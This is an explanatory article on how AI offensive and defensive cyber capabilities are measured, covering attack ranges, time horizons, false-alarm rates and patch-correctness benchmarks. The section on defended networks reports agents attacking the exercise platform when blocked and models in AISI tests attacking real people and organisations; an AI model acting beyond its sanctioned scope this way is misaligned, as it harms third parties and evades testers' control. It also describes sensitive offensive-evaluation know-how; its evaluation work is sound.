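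In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to AISI results quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Ten attempts per version are too few to rule out luck as the reason for the rise from three to six. AISI also charts progress by milestone, and the last milestone, M9, is full takeover of the network. The chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* shows both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reaching M9 in their best attempts. Both models therefore have the highest possible score for furthest stage reached, even if one of them reaches M9 much more often.

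Cooling Tower, AISI's other early range, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. The most recent models in the study by Folkerts and colleagues averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and the best attempt reached three. Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower in April, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the parts of the range that involve ordinary IT.

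The same thing can happen on any range where steps must be completed in order. An agent that can't pass the third step never tries the fourth, so a low score may reflect one obstacle and not measure the agent's ability at later steps. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, so it could handle the industrial part as well.

### Zero Energy

According to Constantin, AISI built its next major test, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. 陈 (2026) reports in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”，英国提醒企业：赶紧查漏洞！* that the simulated company does sensitive commercial research and that the agent gets only a general instruction to break into its network. AISI explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the test is meant to show whether models can discover and exploit an attack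 path on their own when nobody has planted one.

Without a planted route, there is no ready-made list of steps to count, and the main result is simply whether the agent achieved its goal. In AISI's results, the difference between generations is stark:

| Model | Successful attempts | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
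| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra has one attempt fewer because an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Excluding that attempt therefore seems fair. Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate to 92%, which wouldn't change the comparison with Sol. Even twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

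Both Astras have a success rate of 100%, so only time and cost separate them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was a little over a third of its predecessor's, and its median cost was about 40% of its predecessor's. The widely reported figure of five hours comes from its fastest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median time was almost three times as long. Time and cost are less stable measures than steps, because faster servers or a price cut would improve them without any change in the model's ability.

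In all these attempts, safeguards were off, there were no security staff to respond, and a setup error gave the models unintended access to internal systems. If Sol had the same access, the error can't explain why the Astras succeeded and Sol failed, but it may have made the range easier for all three. 陈 reports that, because of these conditions, the test can't show whether the models could avoid detection, stay hidden for long or cause damage in a real network.

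AISI also saw the Astras form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, which it hadn't seen models do before in its ranges. Success rates and step counts don't show this behavior, so someone has to read the records of the attempts to find it.

### Counting captured machines

When a network has several routes through it, testers can count the machines an agent takes over rather than the steps it follows. *AgentCyberRange*, published in June 2026, does this with eight simulated company networks containing 156 internal machines, 113 of which are decoys that play no part in the intended attacks. An agent starts with the address of an entry point and has up to 500 actions and two hours. It must leave a marker file on a machine to get credit for it. Some tasks require the marker to be in a folder reserved for the administrator, which shows that the agent has full control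 rather than an ordinary user's access.

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did best, completing 31.7% of the tasks on average and 43.9% at least once in three attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 came second on both measures, with 15.0% and 22.0%. *AgentCyberRange* labels the averages "Pass@3 (Avg.)", but they are success rates averaged over three attempts. The "Pass@3 (Max)" figures are what other benchmarks call pass@3. Opus 4.7's scores exclude 12 attempts that it stopped for safety reasons.

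In some of the eight networks, the best agents took over nearly every machine they could, while in others they got no further than the entry point. So GPT-5.5's 31.7% average doesn't mean that it usually takes over about a third of a network.

When the researchers also gave the agents a map of the network and details of specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5's average rose to 46.3%. Finding the weaknesses was part of the difficulty, but GPT-5.5 still failed at more than half the tasks even with this help. In one failed case, agents took over an internal wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for the information they needed to continue. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, failed at the same point.

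Counting machines allows for more varied attacks than counting steps, but the researchers acknowledge that their checks may still miss partial progress and valid alternative attacks. A count also gives every machine equal weight, although an intruder may gain more from controlling the server that manages everyone's accounts than from controlling ten workstations.

Some of the networks have antivirus software, honeypots (fake services that raise an alarm when someone accesses them) or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity. Agents repeatedly triggered the honeypots and left warnings in the logs. The main score has no penalty for this, so an agent that set off many alarms gets the same credit for a captured machine as one that set off none.

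### Networks with defenders

Testers can account for detection by counting the alerts an attacker raises, timing how long the defender takes to notice and then block the attacker, or comparing the attacker's success with and without a defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports all of these. The attacker was an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

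The experiments covered two networks from a research platform and two professional training exercises. Sessions on the research networks lasted 60 minutes, and the goal was to capture flags. The training exercises had no fixed time limit and were scored by the number of machines taken over.

| Network | Without a defender | Type of defence | With a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | One machine protected | 4 of 6 |
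| | | All machines protected | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | One machine protected | 18–21 of 30 |
| | | All machines protected | 0 of 30 |
| Company exercise | 11 of 13 machines in 4h 11m | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 in 12h 9m |
| | | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 in 4h 45m |
| Military exercise | 16 machines in about 48h | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 in 6h 53m |
| | | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 in 4h 39m |

Alias Robotics, the company behind the study, sums up these results as a fall in attackers' success from 100% to between 0% and 55%. The 100% is wrong for the 30-machine network, where the attacker took 20 flags, or 67%, without a defender. The 55% is the six machines taken with a defender in the company exercise divided by the eleven taken without one. As a share of all 13 machines, the attacker's success with a defender was 46%. The summary also leaves out the weaker defences. Protecting a single machine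 left the attacker with 60–70% of the flags, and alias2-mini didn't reduce the number of machines lost in the company exercise.

Even the fall from eleven machines to six is uncertain. The attacker took eleven machines in the better of its two undefended sessions but only six in the other, partly because some workstations crashed. In the defended session, taking six machines still gave the attacker control of the company's central account system, so the researchers counted the attack as a success. The clearest effect of the Opus 4.6 defender was to delay the attacker, which took about 12 hours to succeed, compared with about four in the better undefended session.

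The military exercise gives stronger evidence for the defence, but its defended and undefended results cover different lengths of time. The 48 hours without a defender were spread over several sessions, while each defended result comes from one session of less than seven hours. The attacker took three machines in the first undefended session, which lasted just over four hours. That count is a better comparison for the defended result of zero than the eventual total of 16. The total exceeds the 15 machines on the list because the attacker found some that weren't part of the original layout.

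The defenders also had advantages that a real security team may lack. In the two exercises, they started 30 minutes before the attacker and had full documentation of the network, with administrator passwords for its machines. On the 30-machine network, the defenders that completely stopped the attacker did so by blocking traffic until every server was unreachable. At a real company, this would probably cut off customers and staff too, which the count of captured flags doesn't measure.

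The researchers also calculate a "defence success" score, the percentage of flags that the attacker failed to capture. This gives defenders credit for flags that the attacker would have missed anyway. On the 30-machine network, one defender protected a database server that the attacker never reached. The attacker captured 20 flags, the same number as without a defender, but the defender scored 33%.

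Detection times can be just as misleading on their own. In the company exercise, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes but lost 11 machines, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours and lost six. Early detection only helps if the defender then responds usefully. alias2-mini protected the wrong things and eventually locked itself out of its own machine. In the military exercise, Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and blocked it by the 48th minute, without losing a machine.

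The number of alerts is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how the defender sets up its monitoring. Opus 4.6 received 4,157 alerts before it contained the attacker in the military exercise. In the company exercise, it detected 6,192 password-guessing attempts but still lost. A high count may mean that the attacker was noisy, that the monitoring was thorough, or both.

When a session has a time limit, a defense that only slows the attacker can appear to stop it. On the six-machine network, the attacker captured its first flag after 29 minutes without a defender and after 53 minutes when Opus 4.6 protected one machine. In the defended session, the attacker still captured four of the six flags before the hour ended, and it might have captured the other two with more time.

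Defended ranges can also change what an attacking agent tries to do. When the defenders blocked the agent, it sometimes attacked the platform running the exercise, and the researchers had to add explicit limits to its prompt. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that models in AISI's tests went further and attacked "real people and organizations".

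Irregular tests evasion separately from the rest of an attack. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on the evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, compared with 100% and 94% on simulated network attacks. Irregular doesn't explain how it scores evasion, so readers can't treat the 52% as Astra's chance of staying unnoticed in a real network. The evasion tasks are only part of a set of 22 challenges, which is too few for the one-point difference between the models to mean much.

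Irregular also reports that Astra didn't succeed against "fully hardened targets", whereas Astra broke into Zero Energy, a network that AISI had deliberately secured, every time. These results may not conflict, because Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened" and a network can have strong security controls without anyone watching for intruders.

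## Difficulty measured in expert hours or predicted in advance

A success rate means little unless readers know how hard the tasks were. A model that solves 60% of five-minute puzzles may be no help to an attacker, while one that solves 60% of tasks that would each take a specialist a week could be dangerous. A tester can also raise every model's score by adding easy tasks. Comparing results across tests or over several years therefore requires a scale of difficulty, and the usual one is how long a task takes a skilled person.

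### First-solve time

Hacking competitions produce human solving times as a by-product. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) grades the difficulty of its 40 puzzles by first-solve time, which is how long the first team in a competition took to solve each one. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Some earlier puzzle sets graded difficulty by points that organisers assigned before anyone tried the puzzles.

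First-solve time was a good predictor of which puzzles the models of 2024 could solve. Of the puzzles with a first-solve time of 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one of the eight models. No model solved a puzzle with a longer time without guiding questions, though this may partly be because each model had only one attempt of up to 15 actions.

The fastest team's time is much shorter than a typical expert's, and the gap grows with the number of teams. Suppose the median team solves a puzzle in two hours, two-thirds of teams need between one and four hours, and the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The first solution will typically arrive after about 42 minutes in a contest of ten teams, but after only 13 minutes in a contest of a thousand. With guiding questions, GPT-4o solved a puzzle that had a first-solve time of 52 minutes. Zhang and colleagues warn that this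 time is hard to compare with those of the other solved puzzles because the puzzle came from a different competition.

The winners are also unusually well practised. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a contest in which the best human teams worked as fast as the AI agents. Those teams attributed their speed to long experience of competitions and familiarity with the standard techniques.

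For a larger contest with more than 8,000 human teams, Petrov and Volkov measured a puzzle's difficulty by the median participant's time from first opening its files to submitting the flag. By this measure, AI agents could solve about half of the puzzles that took a person an hour. The estimate changed when the researchers counted different shares of the top teams as experts, but stayed within the same order of magnitude. The median is also flawed, because it leaves out people who gave up and includes any breaks the others took.

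### From human times to a time horizon

Petrov and Volkov's one-hour figure is a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the measure for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon at 50% probability had doubled about every seven months for six years.

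The first step is to determine how long each task takes a human. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks with the same instructions as the agents, then takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. A single slow attempt affects this mean less than it would an ordinary average. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of METR's tasks had no usable measurements, so an expert supplied the time instead.

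The tester then runs an agent on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks to near zero on long ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time in minutes and p is the agent's chance of success. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β measures how sharply success falls each time the task length doubles. Solving for t gives the horizon at any chosen success rate q:

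h(q) = 2^[(α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β]

Suppose an agent attempts each of four tasks 100 times.

| Expert time | Successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 98 |
| 16 minutes | 88 |
| 64 minutes | 50 |
| 256 minutes | 12 |

The curve that best fits these results has an α of about 6 and a β of about 1. At a 50% success rate, the logarithm in the formula is zero, so the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. At 80%, the logarithm is 1.39 and the horizon falls to 24 minutes. The curve also predicts a 29% success rate on two-hour tasks, although the tester set no tasks of that length.

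A second agent could have the same 64-minute horizon at 50% but a β of only 0.5. Its success rate would fall more gradually as tasks got longer, and its 80% horizon would be about 9 minutes. A 50% horizon from one study therefore can't be compared directly with an 80% horizon from another.

A horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not the time an agent spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours of running time for Zero Energy, but that figure does not measure how long an expert would have taken.

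The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model, and a model doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

How closely human time tracks difficulty for AI depends on the tasks. METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work. Even within METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rose as human time increased from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

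### AISI's doubling times

AISI calculates horizons from its shorter, self-contained cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes.

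AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months, which would multiply them by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. With any single model left out, the later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software results.

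Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. If AISI's tasks have a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, as METR's do, some of the earlier acceleration may have come from models crossing it, since Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes falls in that range. Nguyen and Fithian studied only METR's tasks, though, so their work doesn't show whether AISI's have the same flat stretch.

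### Running out of long tasks

A horizon can't be estimated from successes alone. If a model solves every task, however long, the results don't show where its success rate would start to fall, and a horizon of twenty hours fits them about as well as one of two hundred.

AISI's suite had almost reached this point by the spring of 2026. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. The top of the scale therefore depends on six tasks whose lengths are uncertain, because AISI has few human baselines for them.

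AISI says that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates are so high that horizons become impossible to calculate. But AISI's ranges allow up to 100 million tokens, forty times as many, so the published horizons show what models can do with relatively few tokens. A model can lengthen its horizon by wasting fewer tokens, even if it can't solve anything new under a much higher limit.

Adding long tasks helps only for a while. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take at least eight hours, but its 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 still ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Analytical choices also matter more near the top of the scale. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had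 less effect on older ones.

Human baselines for much longer tasks would be expensive. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so timing people on thirty 40-hour tasks would take roughly 4,800 hours of specialist work. Those tasks might become too easy for the models soon afterwards, as Zero Energy did.

AISI also has a scale that doesn't require timing people. It grades tasks by the expertise they demand, from "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, up to "expert". These levels are easier to assign but too coarse for calculating a doubling time. They can still show how far one model trails another. On 70 tasks, AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 was about as good as the strongest cyber models released four months earlier.

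### The Lyptus study

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, has independently checked AISI's trend. In a first attempt in June 2025, its founder, Sean Peters, estimated that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes and that horizons were doubling about every five months. He gave each model one attempt per task and relied heavily on AI help to estimate how long the tasks take humans, and his longest tasks were all competition puzzles.

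Peters had also based his estimates of how long other puzzles took mainly on Cybench's first-solve times. When a reader objected that these were hard to compare with ordinary human times, Peters agreed that they might be a major reason his horizons were so much lower than METR's. If a champion team solves a puzzle in 10 minutes and that becomes its recorded time, a model that solves it gets credit for only 10 minutes of work, even if most professionals would need an hour.

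An error like this affects the horizon more than the doubling time. If every recorded time is six times too short, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time is wrong only if that factor varies with task length.

The new study by Peters and colleagues covers 291 tasks and bases its human times on work with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 and 5.7 months for models since 2024. The starting date makes a large difference, but 5.7 months is fairly close to AISI's 4.7 months, despite different tasks and a different success threshold. That agreement makes it less likely that either result is a quirk of one set of tasks.

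The horizons themselves are much less certain. GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, the researchers got the second figure by rerunning the tasks that the model had failed.

Some of that increase may come from retrying failed tasks rather than from the extra tokens. In the four-task example above, retrying each failure once with the same budget would raise the agent's 50% horizon from 64 minutes to about 118 if the attempts were independent. The effect would be smaller for a model that tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Lyptus's increase was more than threefold, so the larger budget probably accounts for much of it, but rerunning the successes as well would have given a cleaner comparison.

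### Predicting difficulty on real products

When a tester builds a task around a planted or known flaw, an expert can time the solution or at least judge how hard it is. Irregular used to grade such tasks into tiers, and models' average success rate on the hard tier rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. But nobody knows beforehand whether a current phone or database contains a flaw that would let an attacker reach the goal, so there is no known solution to time.

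Irregular instead predicts the difficulty of the challenges in FrontierCyber, its suite of real products. According to *FrontierCyber*, each challenge fixes the system under attack, the goal, and the agent's starting access, tools and budget, but leaves the route open. Before any model runs, Irregular scores the challenge and places it in the Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite band. The score depends on factors such as how readable and exposed the code is, how closely researchers have examined it, how many flaws they have found over time, how strong its protections are, and how many steps an attack would probably need. For phones and other devices, Irregular starts from a comparable piece of software and adjusts the score for the type of access, the goal and the device's settings.

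After the runs, Irregular checks its predictions against what the models did. A full solution requires proof from the system itself, such as a hidden flag, but Irregular also looks for partial progress. In one case it installed an app with a distinctive name on a phone. A web browser shouldn't reveal which other apps a phone has, so if a model working through the browser mentions the name in its reasoning, it has probably found a flaw, even if it never reaches the goal. Experts review findings that automatic checks can't settle.

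These corrections have to be separate from the scores that readers compare. If Irregular moved every challenge that models solved into the Easy band, success would fall neatly from band to band however poor the original predictions had been. For the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular describes the challenges as grouped by predicted difficulty, and the results are far from neat:

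| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Challenges solved, all bands | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, but the difference could easily be luck. If the three lower bands were about equal in size, each would have around 70 challenges, and three percentage points would be a difference of about two challenges. Still, Sol's success didn't fall at all across three bands that Irregular expected to be progressively harder, and that needs explaining.

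One explanation is that the predictions were poor. Irregular can judge how carefully a program was written but can't know whether it has a usable flaw, so an Easy challenge may have no solution and a heavily protected product may have one obvious mistake. What makes a system hard for people may also differ from what makes it hard for a model. Or Sol might have been good at a few kinds of target that happened to be spread evenly across the bands.

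Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, far more than in any other band, so the Easy label seems to identify targets that are easier for a stronger model. But Astra also scored nine percentage points higher on Hard than on Medium. Although that gap could be chance too, neither model's results give any reason to think that the Hard challenges were harder than the Medium ones, so a claim that a model has "reached the Hard band" would mean little. Irregular itself recommends judging a model across the whole suite rather than by individual challenges, because any single prediction may be wrong.

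The Elite band is a clearer limit, but it may contain few challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply that at most about 30 of the 226 challenges are Elite. A model that failed all 30 could still have a true success rate of about 12% on such challenges.

Comparisons also have to use the same version of the suite at the same time, since patches and newly published flaws change how hard a product is to attack. On the version that both models attempted, Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had earlier reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, and comparing that result, about 10%, with Astra's 38% would make the improvement look fourfold.

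Once a model finds a solution, an expert can estimate how long a person would have needed. After Sol found and exploited a database flaw, Irregular estimated that the same work would typically take an experienced practitioner several days. Such estimates could place solved challenges on the same scale as AISI's timed tasks. They can't do this for the Elite challenges until a model or a person solves one.

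## Finding and fixing vulnerabilities

An attacker can usually discard a model's wrong guesses easily, but a defender who uses a model to search code has to check every warning, then repair each real flaw without breaking the program. Tests of defensive work therefore count false alarms as well as successes, and need a way to tell real repairs from ones that only look right.

### Counting false alarms

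Suppose a model reads a program one function at a time (a function is a named block of code that does one job) and labels each function flawed or sound. Testers describe the results with four measures:

- Recall is the share of flawed functions that the model flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are flawed.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound functions that the model flags by mistake.
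- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 functions are flawed, and the model has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags nine of the flawed functions and about 49 of the 990 sound ones. Only nine of its roughly 58 alarms are correct, so its precision is about 15% and its F1 is 0.26.

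The precision is this low because the base rate, the share of functions that are flawed, is low. If half of the 1,000 functions were flawed, the same model would raise 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, for a precision of 95%. Accuracy, the share of all functions labelled correctly, is even less helpful when flaws are rare. In the original example, the model labels 95% of the functions correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

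Precision matters to a maintainer with an hour a week to spare, because false alarms use up that hour. Suppose a stricter setting finds only five of the ten flaws but wrongly flags just 0.5% of sound functions. It raises about ten alarms, half of them correct, which suits the maintainer much better. A team auditing hospital software before release would probably prefer the original setting, because checking 58 functions is far less work than reading 1,000, and the team would miss one flaw instead of five. For an audit, recall matters most, as long as someone has time to go through the alarms. The stricter setting has the higher F1, 0.50 against 0.26, but F1 weights precision and recall equally, which neither the maintainer nor the auditors would do.

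*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) reports figures of this kind for 150 functions in C, Java and Python. Its counts imply that 78 of the functions were flawed and 72 were sound. The last column of the table gives the precision that the same recall and false-positive rates would produce if only 1% of functions were flawed.

| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% are flawed |
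|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 85% | 10% | 90% | 8% |
| Codex 5.3 | 82% | 15% | 85% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 28% | 78% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 36% | 73% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 43% | 70% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90% | 46% | 68% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 33% | 71% | 2% |

At a realistic base rate, even the best of these models would raise about eleven false alarms for every real flaw. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026, and they had to give a single yes-or-no verdict on each function without running the code to check.

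SuperIntel Defense-LLM is Dahiya and colleagues' own product, and they argue in their paper that security needs specialised models like it. The evidence for its lead over Codex 5.3 is thin, since it raised seven false alarms on 72 sound functions and Codex raised eleven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The F1 scores in the paper also make some rivals look worse than the usual formula would. Each score appears to be the average of the F1 for spotting flawed functions and the F1 for spotting sound ones. Sonnet 4.6 scores 0.74 this way but would score 0.80 by the usual formula, while the Defense model's 0.87 would hardly change.

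Dahiya and colleagues also had agents attack five running web applications containing 118 known flaws, without access to the source code. Precision can be calculated for this test, but the false-positive rate can't, because nobody can count the places in an application that have no flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro, following a structured testing procedure the researchers wrote, found 48 of the flaws and reported 45 that didn't exist, for a recall of 41% and a precision of 52%.

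The procedure seems to have helped a lot. Going by the counts for the five applications, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 17 of the 118 flaws with only a general instruction, 36 when it also had professional security tools, and 83 with the tools and the procedure. The first two totals are 14% and 31% of the flaws, but the paper's abstract gives much lower coverage for those set-ups, 4–8% and 10–19%. The gain from the procedure is large even using the higher figures, though the researchers wrote both the procedure and the applications.

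### Confirming a reported flaw

A model can describe a flaw convincingly and be wrong, so testers often ask for a proof of concept, an input that makes the program misbehave. For programs in C and C++, they build the software with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks and halts the program with an error report when, for example, it reads memory it shouldn't. Such a crash proves that something is wrong, but not that the model found the flaw it described.

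*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the set of 1,507 real vulnerabilities, deals with this by running each input on the software from before and after the developers' fix. An attempt succeeds only if the input crashes the earlier version and not the later one. This ties the crash to one specific flaw without an expert having to judge it, which allows the test to be so large. The best model tested, GPT-5, succeeded on 22% of a sample of 300 tasks. That score is now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger models have come out since.

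CyberGym leaves out several parts of a defender's work. It doesn't test repair, and it gives the agent a short description of the flaw, typically with its type, cause and rough location. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9% of the flaws with that description and 3.5% without it. Every program in the set contains the flaw in question, so the score doesn't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm about sound code. CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++, and an agent passes by causing a crash, even if an attacker couldn't exploit it.

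An agent that triggers a different flaw from the one described also scores zero, even if the flaw is real. In 759 cases, agents' inputs crashed the supposedly fixed version. Wang and colleagues investigated and found nine previously unknown flaws and 18 cases in which the developers' original fix was incomplete.

Agents then searched the latest versions of 431 projects without a description of any vulnerability. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which came down to 22 distinct zero-days once people had traced the causes and removed duplicates. Counting crashes would therefore have overstated its discoveries by more than a factor of two.

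### What makes a patch correct

A patch is a change to a program's code meant to remove a flaw. A correct patch stops the known exploit, preserves everything the program is supposed to do, and removes the underlying cause. Testers can rerun the known exploit and use the project's own tests to check much of the program's behaviour. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch that passes both checks "plausible", to distinguish it from a correct one.

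A patch can pass both checks without fixing the flaw. The lending-library site, for example, has a flaw that lets a visitor read a private file. Suppose an agent patches the site to refuse any request for that file. The known exploit now fails, and every page still works for ordinary users, so the patch passes both checks. But a visitor can still use the flaw to read every other private file on the server.

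*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler prepared data in the wrong form, and another part of mruby crashed when it tried to use that data. The developers corrected the compiler, but an agent instead added a check at the point of the crash. The check stopped the reported crash, but similar operations elsewhere could still fail, and some inputs that didn't crash would now silently produce wrong answers.

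To find out how common such patches are, Shen and colleagues built 213 repair tasks from real C and C++ flaws. They ran each patched program on the original crashing input and many variations of it. They also ran the project's tests and compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of a version they had repaired by hand. The table shows four of the eleven agents they tested, each named by its scaffold and model.

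| Agent | Stops the known crash | Also stops related crashes | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

A tester who checked only whether patches stopped the known crash would rate GPT-5 well above Gemini 3.5 Flash, although Gemini solved slightly more of the tasks. The gap between the first and last columns is probably wider than it would be for typical flaws, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash site. Patching the crash site is usually a mistake for such flaws, and it was the mistake the agents made most often. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the known crash but failed another check, 41 only added a guard near the crash site.

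Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task improved Codex's score only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%. Larger budgets have brought much bigger gains on many attack tasks. A higher limit doesn't help when an agent judges its work finished and stops before spending the rest of its budget.

Contamination can inflate patching scores too, since the developers' fixes for old flaws are public. On an earlier benchmark, SEC-bench, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches closely matched the developers' own. Some of these matches may be coincidence, because many flaws have one obvious fix, such as adding a missing length check. For their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and rewrote the surrounding code, and close matches fell to almost none.

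Even the stricter checks miss some bad patches. When Shen and colleagues read the Codex patches that had passed every check, they judged that 7.1% still left part of the cause in place. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid because rerunning inputs tests only the routes to a flaw that those inputs take. Expert review is usually more reliable, but it is too slow for a large backlog.

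Another approach is to attack each patch after accepting it. In *P2Patch* (2026), which covered 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java, an attacking agent got past accepted patches in 41% of runs. After the repairing agent received those failures as feedback, the final patches passed a larger share of held-back security checks, but not all of them.

### From discovery to repair in one run

In PatchBench, the agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the agent can find the flaw itself. Its 920 tasks come in two forms. In one, the agent receives the crashing input and only has to write a patch. In the other, it receives only the code and must find a flaw, prove it with a crash and repair it.

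| Model | Patch only | Find, prove and patch | Of which, fixed the recorded flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |

All these runs had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes. Without the limit, Opus 4.6, which costs more per token, found and fixed the flaw in 62.6% of tasks. Most of the models' failures came at the finding stage. GPT-5.4 proved a flaw in 67.9% of tasks and produced an accepted patch in nearly all of those.

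The last column is lower because large programs often contain several flaws, and the agents frequently found one other than the flaw on record. Shi and colleagues count these finds as successes, which makes sense for a defender who wants to remove any flaw. The last column is more useful to someone who needs a particular flaw fixed.

A patch was "accepted" if it stopped the crash and the project's tests still passed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some accepted patches were shallow guards that left the defect in place, and they recommend that people review agents' patches before using them. Their result is good evidence that difficulty finding flaws limited these agents, but the patching scores are probably too high.

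### What a bounty measures

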